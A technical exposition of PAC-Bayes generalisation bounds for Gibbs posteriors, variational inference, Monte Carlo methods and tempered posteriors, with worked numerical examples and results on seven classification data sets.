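A certificate and an oracle bound serve different purposes and require different information about q. Alquier explains that we cannot tell from a certificate of 0.12 whether more data would improve it, or whether 0.12 is already the best the chosen set of predictors can do. An oracle bound addresses both questions, but nobody can compute it from a data set because it contains the unknown R.

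A certificate depends only on r(q) and KL(q‖π), so the analyst doesn't have to know how far q is from G, and the algorithm need not have converged. Alquier and colleagues used this when they trained a variational approximation to rank the 32,556 examples in the Adult data set. They plotted a 95 per cent bound on the ranking error after each iteration, showing how the guarantee improved as the algorithm ran.

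An oracle bound for q is useful only if someone can show in advance that KL(q‖G) will be small compared with λ, which is hard in general. Variational inference minimises KL(q‖G) over a family of distributions, so one can bound the minimum by finding a single member of the family with a small KL divergence from G. This argument does not carry over to EP, which works with the KL divergence in the other direction.

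The charge is also hard to measure afterwards, because it depends on Z. Any other candidate q′ gives a lower limit on it. If J(q) = 0.100 and J(q′) = 0.085, then J(G) is at most 0.085, and the charge for q is at least 0.015. Trying more candidates never gives a useful upper limit, because the next one might have a lower J. The lowest training error of any predictor gives a crude upper limit, because J(G) can't be smaller than that error. If it is 0.04, the charge for q is at most 0.06.

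Catoni studied a related divergence in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, where the Gibbs distribution uses the true risk R in place of r. He calls controlling this divergence "the crux of the matter", derives an upper bound on it from the data, and uses the bound to compare posteriors from different models.

### Gaussian approximations

Suppose π is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each of d directions, and q is a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s in each direction. Then, as Alquier gives it,

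KL(q‖π) = |m|²/(2σ²) + (d/2)(s²/σ² + log(σ²/s²) − 1).

In the Gaussian version of the worked example, each of the 25 weights contributes 0.18 nats for its mean and 1.81 nats for its width. If q has a full covariance matrix Σ, the formula becomes

KL(q‖π) = ½ (|m|²/σ² + trace(Σ)/σ² − d − log det(Σ/σ²)).

The Laplace method, Gaussian variational inference and EP all return m and Σ, so this formula applies to all three. Evaluating it takes a fraction of a second with a few hundred weights. For a neural network with 400,000 weights, Σ would have 160 billion entries, so it is usually replaced by a Gaussian with a separate variance for each weight.

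If q is Gaussian but the prior π is not, KL(q‖π) is still manageable. The average of log q under q has a closed form, and if the weights are independent under π, the average of log π under q requires only one-dimensional integrals.

The bound also requires the average training error r(q). For a linear classifier with q = N(m, Σ), θ·x is Gaussian, so the probability that a θ drawn from q misclassifies the example (x, y) is Φ(−y m·x/√(xᵀΣx)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Averaging this probability over the training examples gives r(q) exactly.

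For other predictors, one can draw weight vectors from q, average their training errors, and add a margin for the finite number of draws. *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard inequality, which again uses the binary kl. With 10,000 independent draws, an average training error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.01, r(q) is at most 0.057. The 0.01 is added to the PAC-Bayes bound's own failure probability, δ.

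### Monte Carlo samples

Monte Carlo methods can come closer to G than any Gaussian, but they are harder to certify. A finite set of sampled weight vectors, like a single one, has an infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior. The distribution the sampler draws from has a finite divergence, but its density usually has no formula. The samples can be used to estimate how well typical weight vectors fit the data, but not the density, which is needed to compute the divergence.

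One way round this is to assume that the samples come from G itself. Setting q = G in the identity gives KL(G‖π) = −log Z − λ r(G), so the problem reduces to estimating Z. The derivative of −log Z with respect to λ is r(G), the mean training error of the Gibbs posterior, and −log Z is zero at λ = 0. So −log Z is the area under the curve of mean training error against inverse temperature, from zero to λ. Physicists have long known this formula, and Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025) use it in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*. Subtracting λ r(G) shows that KL(G‖π) is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at its final height.

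Suppose the mean training error averages 0.3 for inverse temperatures λ between 0 and 100, averages 0.06 between 100 and 1,000, and is 0.05 at 1,000. The area under the curve is 30 + 54 = 84, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 gives KL(G‖π) = 34 nats. A method whose training error falls at small λ therefore has a smaller KL divergence than one that reaches the same training error only at large λ.

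Ujváry and colleagues estimated the area for small neural networks by sampling at a series of inverse temperatures, with four chains of 5,000 samples for each configuration. They used the trapezium rule, which they show overestimates the area, so this error loosens the bound without invalidating it. But they acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the assumptions the bound needs for Markov chain samples, and they report estimates under several sets of assumptions.

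The remaining difficulty is that the samples do not come exactly from G. If ν is the distribution of the chain when it stops, the identity gives

KL(ν‖π) = KL(ν‖G) − λ r(ν) − log Z.

So a certificate for a Monte Carlo method requires an upper bound on KL(ν‖G), which the analyst can ignore when q is Gaussian. Maurer and colleagues say that existing convergence guarantees for Langevin algorithms, which follow the gradient of the loss with added noise, are not good enough to give bounds that are both practical and rigorous. Their experiments use a heuristic calibration instead.

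Maurer and colleagues also describe an argument by Harel and colleagues that avoids both Z and the convergence question. If a Markov chain leaves G unchanged, its KL divergence from G never increases as it runs. A chain that starts from the prior therefore always has KL(ν‖G) ≤ KL(π‖G), and by the identity KL(π‖G) = λ r(π) + log Z. Substituting this into the formula for KL(ν‖π) cancels the two log Z terms and leaves

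KL(ν‖π) ≤ λ (r(π) − r(ν)).

This limit holds however briefly the chain runs, and the analyst can estimate every term in it. But it requires G to be exactly stationary for the chain, which fails for some popular Langevin algorithms, including the version that uses small batches of data.

For a linear classifier with a Gaussian prior centred at zero, r(π) is 0.5 under 0-1 loss. If the chain reaches a training error of 0.05 at λ = 1,000, KL(ν‖π) is at most 450 nats, and with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the binary-kl form bounds the risk by 0.144. With the same training error at λ = 10,000, the limit on the KL rises to 4,500 nats and the risk bound to 0.475, barely below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

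## Variational inference, where the guarantee can be proved in advance

Variational inference (VI) has an oracle bound without the unknown term KL(q‖G)/λ. The proof of the oracle bound for the Gibbs posterior G uses only that G minimises J(q) = r(q) + KL(q‖π)/λ over all distributions. VI minimises J over a family F of tractable distributions, so the same proof works with F in place of all distributions.

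### The bound over a family

Let q̃ be the member of F with the smallest J, so that J(q̃) is at most J(ρ) for every ρ in F. The rest of the oracle proof is unchanged and gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every ρ in F,

R(q̃) ≤ R(ρ) + 2(KL(ρ‖π) + log(2/δ))/λ + λ/(4n).

We can then pick the ρ in F that makes the right-hand side smallest. The resulting inequality is Theorem 4.2 of Alquier and colleagues, for a loss between 0 and 1. The Gibbs posterior satisfies the same inequality with ρ ranging over all distributions.

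The theorem also gives the exact difference between the two bounds. Let π* be the distribution proportional to π(θ) exp(−λR(θ)/2), which is a Gibbs posterior with the true risk in place of the training error and half the inverse temperature. The bound for F exceeds the bound for all distributions by 2/λ times the smallest KL(ρ‖π*) over ρ in F. If some Gaussian is within 5 nats of π* and λ = 1,000, using a Gaussian family adds at most 0.01 to the guarantee. Unlike G, π* does not depend on the training set, so one can study this difference before collecting any data.

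Chérief-Abdellatif gives a shorter proof for the average over training sets. The linear form has a version for that average, without the log(1/δ) term. The average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the averages, and r(ρ) averages to R(ρ) for any fixed ρ. Therefore

average of R(q̃) ≤ R(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ + λ/(8n) for every ρ in F.

The factor of 2 disappears, as it did for the Gibbs posterior.

### The extended prior mass condition

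A concrete guarantee requires a ρ in F that has low risk and is close to the prior. For the Gibbs posterior, ρ can be the truncated prior from the previous section, which keeps only the predictors whose risk is within r of the best. Under a common assumption, the prior mass condition, these predictors have prior probability at least (r/c)ᵈ for some constants c and d, so the KL divergence of the truncated prior from π is at most d log(c/r).

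A truncated prior is usually not in F. If F contains only Gaussians, for example, we cannot use a distribution that stops abruptly at the edge of a region. Chérief-Abdellatif therefore assumes an extended prior mass condition. For each n, the family must contain a distribution whose risk exceeds the best achievable risk by at most order 1/λ and whose KL divergence from the prior stays constant as n grows, both up to logarithmic factors. For a bounded loss, VI then has an excess risk of order λ/n + 1/λ, again up to logarithms, which is the same rate as for the Gibbs posterior. With λ proportional to √n, both terms shrink like 1/√n.

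Some families fail the condition. Suppose there is one weight, the risk rises by one unit for each unit of distance from the best θ, and F contains only Gaussians with a standard deviation of at least 0.1. Every member of F then has an excess risk of at least 0.08, however much data there is. A family of single points fails because its members are too concentrated, which makes their KL divergence from a continuous prior infinite. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) uses a similar condition for a robust alternative to the Bayesian posterior, but requires closeness to the true distribution instead of low risk. It calls the condition "a genuine requirement on the approximation capacity" of the family.

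A restrictive family can satisfy the condition with only a slightly slower convergence rate. *Consistency of variational inference for Besov priors in non-linear inverse problems* (2025) studies the recovery of an unknown function from indirect, noisy measurements, using a family that treats the unknown coefficients as independent. The variational posterior converges at the exact posterior's rate up to a logarithmic factor. That factor comes from the independence assumption, and the paper suggests a richer family could remove it.

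### Gaussian families and a Lipschitz loss

The condition is easy to check for Gaussians if the loss is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving θ by a distance t changes the loss on any example by at most Lt. For example, the logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so the probability that a logistic model gives to the wrong label is a 1-Lipschitz loss if no input vector is longer than 4.

Alquier works through the case of a prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each of d directions. Let θ* be the best weight vector, and let ρ be a Gaussian centred at θ* with standard deviation s in each direction. A draw from ρ lies at an average distance of at most s√d from θ*, so

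R(ρ) ≤ R(θ*) + L s√d.

A small s keeps the risk low but increases the KL divergence, though only logarithmically. With s = σ/√n, the formula for two Gaussians gives

KL(ρ‖π) ≤ |θ*|²/(2σ²) + (d/2) log n.

The excess risk of ρ is then Lσ√(d/n), which shrinks like 1/√n, and the KL divergence grows only like log n, so the condition holds.

For example, suppose d = 25, σ = 1, L = 1 and |θ*| = 3. With n = 10,000, the KL divergence is at most 120 nats. The bound is smallest when λ is about 3,100, and VI's risk then exceeds the best by at most 0.127 on average over training sets. A narrower ρ, with s = 0.0016, lowers this bound to 0.096 at the same λ. With a million examples and s = σ/√n, the bound is 0.014.

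Alquier obtains the same limit for the Gibbs posterior as for the variational Gaussian because he uses a Gaussian ρ in both proofs. The shared limit therefore doesn't show that the two predict equally well.

### Linear classifiers under 0-1 loss

The 0-1 loss is not Lipschitz, because it jumps between 0 and 1 when an example crosses the decision boundary, but its average over inputs can still change gradually as the weights change. Alquier and colleagues assume that two weight vectors of length 1 disagree on a new input with probability at most c times the distance between them. If inputs point in all directions with equal probability, this holds with c = 1/2. It can fail if many inputs are identical, since a tiny movement of the boundary could then change all their predictions.

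They consider three Gaussian families. The smallest has one variance shared by all the weights. The mean-field family has a separate variance for each weight but treats the weights as independent. The largest family allows a full covariance matrix. Each family contains the previous one, so a ρ from the smallest gives a bound for all three. With λ = √(nd) and a prior standard deviation of 1/√d, the bound is

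R(q̃) ≤ R(θ*) + √(d/n) log(4en) + c/√n + √d/(4n√n) + 2 log(2/δ)/√(nd).

The second term on the right is the largest, so VI's risk is within about √(d/n) log n of the best linear classifier's. The Gibbs posterior has the same guarantee.

With 25 weights and 10,000 examples, the bound on the excess risk is 0.60, which is useless for a binary classifier. Alquier and colleagues point out that these choices of λ and prior width are not necessarily the best in practice. They also use a constant in Hoeffding's lemma that is four times larger than necessary. With the constant from the earlier proof and λ = 4,000, the same argument gives a bound of 0.195.

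A better rate is possible if good classifiers resemble the best one, θ*. The margin condition requires the probability that exactly one of θ and θ* misclassifies an example to be at most C times the excess risk R(θ) − R(θ*). Suppose a linear rule determines the true labels and a recording fault flips 10 per cent of them at random. A classifier that disagrees with the rule on a fraction D of inputs has an excess risk of 0.8D, so the condition holds with C = 1.25.

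The condition helps because the proof can compare the losses of θ and θ* on each example instead of looking at the loss of θ alone. If θ is nearly as good as θ*, the two losses are the same on most examples, so their difference fluctuates little from one training set to another. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, replaces Hoeffding's lemma, and λ can then grow in proportion to n instead of √n. With λ = 2n/(C + 2), Theorem 4.3 of Alquier and colleagues becomes

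R(q̃) − R(θ*) ≤ (2C + 1)(R(ρ) − R(θ*)) + (C + 1)(C + 2)(KL(ρ‖π) + log(2/δ))/n

for every ρ in F. Since KL(ρ‖π) grows like d log n, the excess risk is of order d log(n)/n. Within a factor of log n, this is the best rate any method can achieve under the condition.

The table gives the limits on excess risk for 25 weights and δ = 0.05. The middle column uses the best λ.

| Training examples | No margin condition | Margin condition, C = 1.25 |
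|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.0023 |

The faster rate doesn't provide a certificate, because the training-set version of this bound contains r(θ*), the training error of the unknown best classifier. The analyst also has to know or guess C to set λ.

### Misclassification on seven data sets

Alquier and colleagues tested mean-field and full-covariance VI on seven standard data sets. Their reference method was sequential Monte Carlo, which starts with random weight vectors from the prior and moves them through a series of Gibbs posteriors as λ rises to its final value. They also included a linear support vector machine, a standard non-Bayesian classifier. They chose the settings by cross-validation, and where a data set had no predefined test set, they held out half the data. The table shows the percentage of cases each method misclassified.

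| Data set | Inputs | Mean-field VI | Full-covariance VI | Sequential Monte Carlo | Linear support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima (diabetes) | 7 | 31.0 | 21.3 | 22.3 | 21.6 |
| German Credit | 60 | 32.0 | 33.6 | 32.0 | 33.2 |
| DNA | 180 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 5.1 |
| SPECTF | 22 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 21.4 |
| Glass | 10 | 34.6 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 6.5 |
| Indian | 11 | 48.0 | 25.5 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
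| Breast | 10 | 35.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Full-covariance VI was much faster than sequential Monte Carlo and did at least as well on every data set except German Credit. Mean-field VI was far worse on four of the seven data sets, even though the theory gives both families the same bound.

The mean-field family may be too small, or the algorithm may have stopped at a poor local minimum of J. Alquier and colleagues mention both explanations without choosing between them. A rough calculation for the Breast data suggests the second. A mean-field Gaussian with the same mean as the full-covariance solution, and very small variances, would misclassify few cases. Narrowing ten weights to a hundredth of the prior's width adds about 41 nats to the KL divergence, which raises J by 0.041 at λ = 1,000. Reducing the training error from 35 per cent to 1 per cent would lower J by far more. The family therefore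 contained a much better distribution than the one the algorithm returned, unless cross-validation selected a λ of around 100 or less.

Sequential Monte Carlo can fail too. On the DNA data, all three Bayesian methods misclassified 23.6 per cent of cases, while the support vector machine found a linear classifier that misclassified 5.1 per cent. A method can therefore agree with the reference and still be far from the best achievable risk.

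### Stopping before the minimum

The theorems above describe the exact minimiser of J over F, but an algorithm returns some other member q of the family. If J(q) exceeds the minimum by at most η, the proof still works with J(q) ≤ J(ρ) + η, and the bound on the risk rises by η. The difficulty is bounding η in advance.

For the 0-1 loss, J is not convex and may have several local minima, so an algorithm that only moves downhill can get stuck. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y θ·x), avoids this problem. It is convex in θ and never smaller than the 0-1 loss. Alquier and colleagues show that the hinge loss makes J convex in the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian q, and that the same holds for a full covariance matrix with a suitable parametrisation.

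Convex optimisation comes with guarantees about how quickly an algorithm approaches the minimum. After k steps of an optimal solver, the value of J exceeds the minimum by at most LM/√(1 + k). Here M is a limit on the distance from the starting point to the solution, and L is a limit on how steeply J can change within that distance. The risk bound in their Theorem 6.2 is the bound for exact VI plus this term:

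R(q after k steps) ≤ R(θ*) + LM/√(1 + k) + about (b/2)√(d/n) log(n/d).

The risks here are for the hinge loss, and b is the largest absolute value of any input. If LM = 1, the optimisation term falls to 0.01 after about 10,000 steps, and halving it takes four times as many steps. Fixing all the variances at 1/n and fitting only the mean gives a smoother problem. The optimisation error after k steps then shrinks like 1/(1 + k)², so it could reach 0.01 in about ten steps if the constant is 1. The oracle bounds still hold for this smaller family, because their proofs need only a narrow Gaussian around θ*.

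The hinge loss has no upper limit, so the proof requires bounded inputs and a prior that is not too wide relative to λ. The guarantee for the 0-1 risk is also indirect. A classifier's excess 0-1 risk over the best classifier of any kind is at most its excess hinge risk over the best possible, so if no linear classifier has a hinge risk near the best possible, the guarantee stays weak even with unlimited data.

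In the experiments, VI with the hinge loss misclassified 12.7 per cent of cases on average over the seven data sets, compared with 18.8 per cent for full-covariance VI with the 0-1 loss. The error fell from 23.6 to 4.2 per cent on the DNA data and from 19.6 to 2.8 per cent on the Glass data, but rose from 6.9 to 10.1 per cent on SPECTF. At least on data of this kind, choosing an objective the algorithm can minimise reliably seems to matter more than using the loss the user cares about.

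No such theorem covers non-convex objectives in general, including those for neural networks. Alquier and colleagues used deterministic annealing for the 0-1 loss. It starts at λ = 0, where the solution is the prior, and raises λ in steps, beginning each search at the previous solution. On the diabetes data, the bounds it found were lower on average than those found by searches from random starting points, but it is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

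Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a large table, such as viewers' ratings of films, by assuming that the table is the product of two much thinner ones. Alquier and colleagues considered a family in which the rows of the two thin tables are independent. They proved that restricting the Gibbs posterior to this family adds to the error bound a term of the same order as the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. If someone shows that the Gibbs posterior achieves that rate, VI will achieve it too. This guarantee applies to the best member of the family, and nobody knows whether the usual algorithm finds that member, although it seems to work well in practice.

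### Latent Gaussian models

The results so far leave three gaps, according to Sheth and Khardon. The results cover the randomised predictor but not the averaged one. The bounds become infinite when ρ is a single point, so they don't compare VI directly with the best single predictor. The λ that gives a good rate may also differ from the one ordinary VI uses. With log loss, ordinary VI has λ = n, so the term λ/(8n) in the linear bound stays at 1/8 however large n is.

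Sheth and Khardon close these gaps for latent Gaussian models, which place a Gaussian prior on the unknown quantities, such as the weights in logistic regression. They restrict F to Gaussians whose means are bounded and whose variances lie between fixed lower and upper limits, so no member of F can be very far from the prior in KL divergence.

The restriction lets them separate the algorithm's λ from the one in the proof. Let t > 0 be a number that appears only in the proof. For a loss with range B, the risk of ordinary VI, averaged over training sets, is at most

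R(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/n + K/t + tB²/(2n) for every ρ in F,

where K is the largest KL divergence from the prior of any member of F. The algorithm's weighting appears only in the second term. With t = √n, the last two terms shrink like 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor in K.

The comparison with a single weight vector uses a Taylor expansion. If the second derivatives of the loss are at most H, replacing a weight vector with a Gaussian centred on it, with variance ε in each of d directions, raises the risk by at most εdH/2. The KL divergence grows only like (d/2) log(1/ε), so a small ε keeps both terms small. Sheth and Khardon pass from the randomised predictor to the averaged one using the convexity of log loss in the predicted probability, which implies that the averaged predictor's log loss is never larger than the randomised predictor's. For a single weight vector, the two are equal.

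The resulting bound on excess log loss shrinks at a rate of log(n)/√n, but its constants are large. With 25 weights, H = 5, a loss range of log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats and a suitable prior, I calculate from their formula that the excess log loss is at most 1.05 nats at n = 10,000 and 0.13 nats at n = 1,000,000. For comparison, predicting a binary label with probability one half gives a log loss of only 0.69 nats.

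For the correlated topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of topics, the result covers an existing variational algorithm. For logistic regression and sparse Gaussian processes, it covers a variant that smooths the log loss to give it an upper limit. Sheth and Khardon also acknowledge that their bounds compare VI only with single predictors. The bounds show that VI does almost as well as the best of these, but they can't show any benefit from averaging, which is the usual reason for using Bayesian methods.

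### When VI does better than the Gibbs posterior

On four of the seven data sets, full-covariance VI had a lower error than the Monte Carlo approximation to the Gibbs posterior. Chérief-Abdellatif lists such behaviour among the open questions. Restricting the variational family can act as regularisation, and VI sometimes learns at a faster rate than PAC-Bayes bounds can establish.

The minimum of the bound over the variational family F cannot be lower than its minimum over all distributions, so the bound for VI is at least as large as the bound for the Gibbs posterior. This argument can therefore prove at most that the approximation does not worsen the bound.

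The bound can rank the Gibbs posterior and its variational approximation in the wrong order. In the earlier example, one of 100 classifiers has a training error of 0.05 and the others have 0.06. Suppose their true risks equal their training errors. At λ = 100, the Gibbs posterior spreads its probability so widely that its risk is 0.0597. If F contains only distributions that put all their probability on one classifier, VI picks the best one and has a risk of 0.05. But its KL divergence from the prior is log 100 = 4.6 nats, so its J is 0.096, compared with 0.060 for the Gibbs posterior.

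Chérief-Abdellatif also asks for a finer analysis when J has several minimisers in F. The oracle bound applies equally to all of them, although their predictions may differ greatly.

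## Log loss, temperature and averaged predictions

Most of the bounds so far assume a loss between 0 and 1 and leave λ to the analyst. Applying Bayes' rule fixes both, because the loss is then the log loss and λ equals n. Bayesians also usually predict by averaging over the posterior, whereas the bounds limit the average risk of a single predictor drawn at random from it. PAC-Bayes theory therefore covers standard Bayesian practice only in part.

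### The evidence as a bound

With log loss and λ = n, the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary posterior, because exp(−n r(θ)) is the likelihood. Its normalising constant Z is the evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the training labels before training on any of them. The minimum of J is −(1/n) log Z, so minimising the PAC-Bayes bound is the same as maximising the evidence, as *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) points out.

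Bayesians compare models by their evidence, which tends to favour the simpler of two models that fit about equally well. The bound gives a reason for this without assuming that any of the models is true. By the identity for J, −log Z equals n r(G) + KL(G‖π), so a flexible model lowers the first term by fitting better but raises the second because its KL divergence from its prior is larger. Comparing K models adds log K to the numerator, as trying K values of λ did.

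However, the bound favors one model over another much less strongly than Bayes' rule does. Suppose two models have log evidence of −4,000 and −4,020 on 10,000 examples. If they were equally probable beforehand, the first is now about 485 million times as probable as the second, but their bounds differ by only 0.002 nats per example.

For a regular model with d parameters and n training examples, the log evidence includes a complexity penalty of about (d/2) log n nats, or about 115 nats for 25 weights and 10,000 examples. Many large models are not regular, because whole surfaces of weight vectors give the same predictions. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, Wang and Yang (2026) replace d/2 with the real log canonical threshold, which in effect counts only the directions in which the risk changes and can be much smaller than d/2.

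### A loss with no upper limit

The proof of the linear form uses Hoeffding's lemma, which needs a loss with a finite range. In logistic regression, the log loss log(1 + exp(−y θ·x)) can grow without limit as θ gets longer, and a Gaussian prior gives some probability to weight vectors of any length.

One option is to leave the average that the lemma would have limited in the bound. Germain and colleagues start from this version:

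R(q) ≤ r(q) + (KL(q‖π) + log(1/δ) + Ψ)/λ,

where Ψ is the logarithm of the average of exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))) over both training sets and the prior. Nobody can compute Ψ, because it depends on the unknown source of the data. But it doesn't depend on q, so the same q minimises the bound whatever Ψ is. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, uses bounds in this way, as objectives to minimise without ever evaluating them. The result is a training method with no certificate.

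A certificate requires an assumption about the tails of the loss. The loss is sub-Gaussian with variance factor s² if the moment generating function of the gap between R(θ) and the loss on one example is no larger than that of a zero-mean Gaussian with variance s². If this holds for every θ, then Ψ ≤ λ²s²/(2n). A loss with range B is sub-Gaussian with s² = B²/4. Germain and colleagues also treat sub-gamma losses, which have heavier tails.

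They apply the sub-gamma result to linear regression with squared loss and a Gaussian prior, but there is a problem with their derivation. It multiplies n averages together as if each example had its own θ, whereas in Ψ all n examples share one θ. A direct calculation for Gaussian inputs with unit variance shows that Ψ is infinite once the prior variance exceeds 1/(2λ). With λ = n = 10,000, this threshold is 0.00005, far smaller than the variance of any prior a statistician would normally choose.

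A simpler remedy is to choose a prior that rules out large losses. If every input vector has Euclidean norm at most 4 and the prior gives probability only to weight vectors with norm at most 1, the log loss of a logistic model lies between 0.018 and 4.018, a range of 4.

### The term that does not shrink

Even if the loss has a finite range B, the last term of the linear form, λB²/(8n), equals B²/8 at λ = n, however large n is. In the logistic example this is 2 nats, while always predicting a probability of 50 per cent gives a log loss of only 0.69 nats.

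Germain and colleagues also use a tighter bound by Catoni, which includes a multiplying factor that depends on the range of the loss. If the negative log evidence is 0.40 nats per example, the bound on the log loss in the logistic example is 1.31 nats. More data would not lower this bound, because the factor doesn't depend on n.

With λ = √n, the added terms vanish as n grows. For a q that is 50 nats from the prior, they come to 0.55 nats at n = 10,000 and 0.055 at n = 1,000,000. But at n = 10,000 this λ raises each example's likelihood to the power 0.01, so the data count for about as much as 100 examples would under Bayes' rule, and the posterior's standard deviations are about ten times as wide. In a regular model, this spread alone adds about d/(2λ) to the log loss of the randomised predictor. With d = 25 weights, that is 0.125 nats at λ = √n and 0.00125 at λ = n. Chérief-Abdellatif likewise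 notes that the λ that suits the bound rules out the 1/n rate that regular models can achieve.

The margin condition, which let λ grow in proportion to n for classifiers, has a counterpart for other losses. Wang and Yang describe how this counterpart gives a rate of 1/n even for some unbounded losses.

### Tempered posteriors

A tempered posterior has λ = αn for some α between 0 and 1. Its guarantee needs no limit on the loss, because the proof measures error differently. Suppose the model is correct, with true parameter θ₀, and write p_θ for the distribution that θ predicts. The Rényi divergence of order α between p_θ and the truth is

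D(θ) = −(1/(1 − α)) log ∫ p_θ^α p_θ₀^(1−α).

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For the fair coin and the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it is 0.22 nats at α = 1/2.

The integral is also the average, over one new example, of (p_θ/p_θ₀)^α. That makes the first step of the proof an exact equation:

average over training sets of exp((1 − α)n D(θ) − αn(r(θ) − r(θ₀))) = 1.

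The other three steps (averaging over the prior, changing the measure to q and applying Markov's inequality) go through as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all q at once,

D(q) ≤ (α/(1 − α))(r(q) − r(θ₀)) + (KL(q‖π) + log(1/δ))/((1 − α)n).

*Bayesian fractional posteriors* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang, 2016) proved this for the tempered posterior, which minimises the right-hand side. *Concentration of tempered posteriors and of their variational approximations* (Alquier and Ridgway, 2017) extended it to every q, including the approximations from VI and the Laplace method. The Rényi divergence here measures only the error of the predictions, and the penalty for moving away from the prior is still the KL divergence. The bound contains the training loss of the unknown θ₀, so it cannot serve as a certificate.

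The guarantee weakens as α approaches 1, the ordinary posterior, because of the factor 1/(1 − α). Suppose the variational family contains a Gaussian that is 120 nats from the prior and has an average log loss 0.001 nats above the best. With 10,000 examples, Alquier and Ridgway's theorem limits VI's Rényi divergence, on average over training sets, to 0.025 at α = 0.5, 0.13 at α = 0.9 and 1.3 at α = 0.99.

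The posterior usually changes little between α = 0.99 and α = 1, and Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that for any fixed data set the tempered posterior converges to the ordinary one as α approaches 1. For well-behaved models, then, the bound grows as α approaches 1 because of the proof, not because the posterior gets worse. But they also cite an example in which the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, yet the ordinary posterior tends to put all its mass on distributions a fixed distance away. The tempered posterior still converges to the truth in that example.

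If the model is wrong, Alquier and Ridgway's bound gains a term equal to α/(1 − α) times the KL divergence between the truth and the best distribution in the model. The bound is useful when the model is nearly right but uninformative when it is badly wrong. Its two sides also measure error in different ways.

### The ordinary posterior

The proof for tempered posteriors fails at α = 1 because the factor 1 − α is then zero, so D(θ) drops out of the equation. As described in the previous section, Sheth and Khardon reached λ = n by keeping the variational family close to the prior and, for logistic regression, by smoothing the loss. Zhang and Gao (2017) avoid both restrictions with a different proof in *Convergence Rates of Variational Posterior Distributions*.

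These results, like the others, require the prior to give enough probability to distributions near the true one. They also need a statistical test that distinguishes the true distribution from distributions far from it, with an error probability that falls exponentially with n, and a prior that puts almost no probability where the test doesn't work. These conditions imply that the exact posterior gives very little probability to distributions far from the true one. The proofs then use the change-of-measure inequality to go from the exact posterior to q, whereas the earlier proofs used it to go from the prior to q.

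The error of VI is therefore at most a constant times the sum of the exact posterior's convergence rate and 1/n times the smallest average KL(q‖posterior) in the variational family. An approximation error of 20 nats adds 0.002 to the sum at n = 10,000. The constant is unspecified, so the theorem gives a rate but not a numerical bound. If the model is wrong, the bound has an extra term for the distance between the truth and the model, which doesn't shrink with more data.

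| Inverse temperature | Error measure | Rate, up to logarithms | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = √n | Excess log loss | 1/√n | Loss with a finite range, enough prior probability near the best θ |
| λ = αn, α < 1 | Rényi divergence from the truth | 1/((1 − α)n) | Correct model, enough prior probability near the truth |
| λ = n | Distance from the truth | 1/n | As for α < 1, plus the tests |

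The rates apply to models with a fixed number of parameters, and for VI the variational family must contain a suitable distribution near the best θ.

Zhang and Gao also show that VI can do better than the exact posterior it approximates. One example is a linear regression in which only a few of many inputs matter and each weight has a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero. The exact posterior spreads over weight vectors with too many non-zero entries. VI with Gaussians of a tiny fixed variance comes close to the lasso, a standard method for such problems, and achieves nearly the best possible rate.

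### Random draws and averages

Suppose a label is decided by a fair coin toss, and q gives equal probability to two models. Model A gives heads a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.1. Each has an expected log loss of (−log 0.9 − log 0.1)/2 = 1.204 nats, so that is also the risk of the randomised predictor. The averaged predictor gives heads its true probability of 0.5, and its expected log loss is 0.693 nats.

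Jensen's inequality, which Sheth and Khardon's proof also relied on, implies that −log of an average is at most the average of −log. Any upper bound on R(q) under log loss is therefore also an upper bound on the averaged predictor's risk. The gap between R(q) and that risk depends on how much the models under q disagree, and it is zero when they all make the same predictions.

The 0-1 loss has no such inequality. The averaged predictor becomes a vote that outputs the label supported by more than half of q. Where the vote is wrong, at least half of q is wrong, so the vote's risk is at most 2R(q). Germain and colleagues note that the factor of two can be reached. If 51 per cent of q errs on the same 40 per cent of inputs and no classifier errs elsewhere, the randomised risk is 0.204 and the vote's risk is 0.40. Voting can also lower the risk. Three equally weighted classifiers that each err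 on a different third of the inputs have a randomised risk of 1/3, but their vote is always right.

For a linear classifier and a Gaussian q with mean m, the majority vote under q gives the same labels as the single weight vector m. The error of m is therefore at most twice the bound for q, even though m has no PAC-Bayes bound of its own. In the worked example, the binary-kl bound of 0.077 would become 0.154.

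### When the model is wrong

PAC-Bayes theory uses the randomised risk as a stand-in for the averaged risk, which can favour the wrong q when the model is wrong. In the coin example, neither model is right. Suppose 10,000 tosses give 5,050 heads, which is within normal chance variation. The likelihood then favours model A by a factor of 9¹⁰⁰, so with equal prior probabilities the ordinary posterior puts practically all its weight on A. The bound also favours A, since J is 1.193 for A alone and 1.204 for the equal mixture. But A alone has a true log loss of 1.204, while the equal mixture's averaged predictor has 0.693.

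More data would not help, because the posterior would keep concentrating on whichever model happened to fit the data better. A smaller λ helps a little here. At λ = √n = 100, the Gibbs posterior gives A a weight of 0.9, and the averaged predictor's log loss falls to 0.957.

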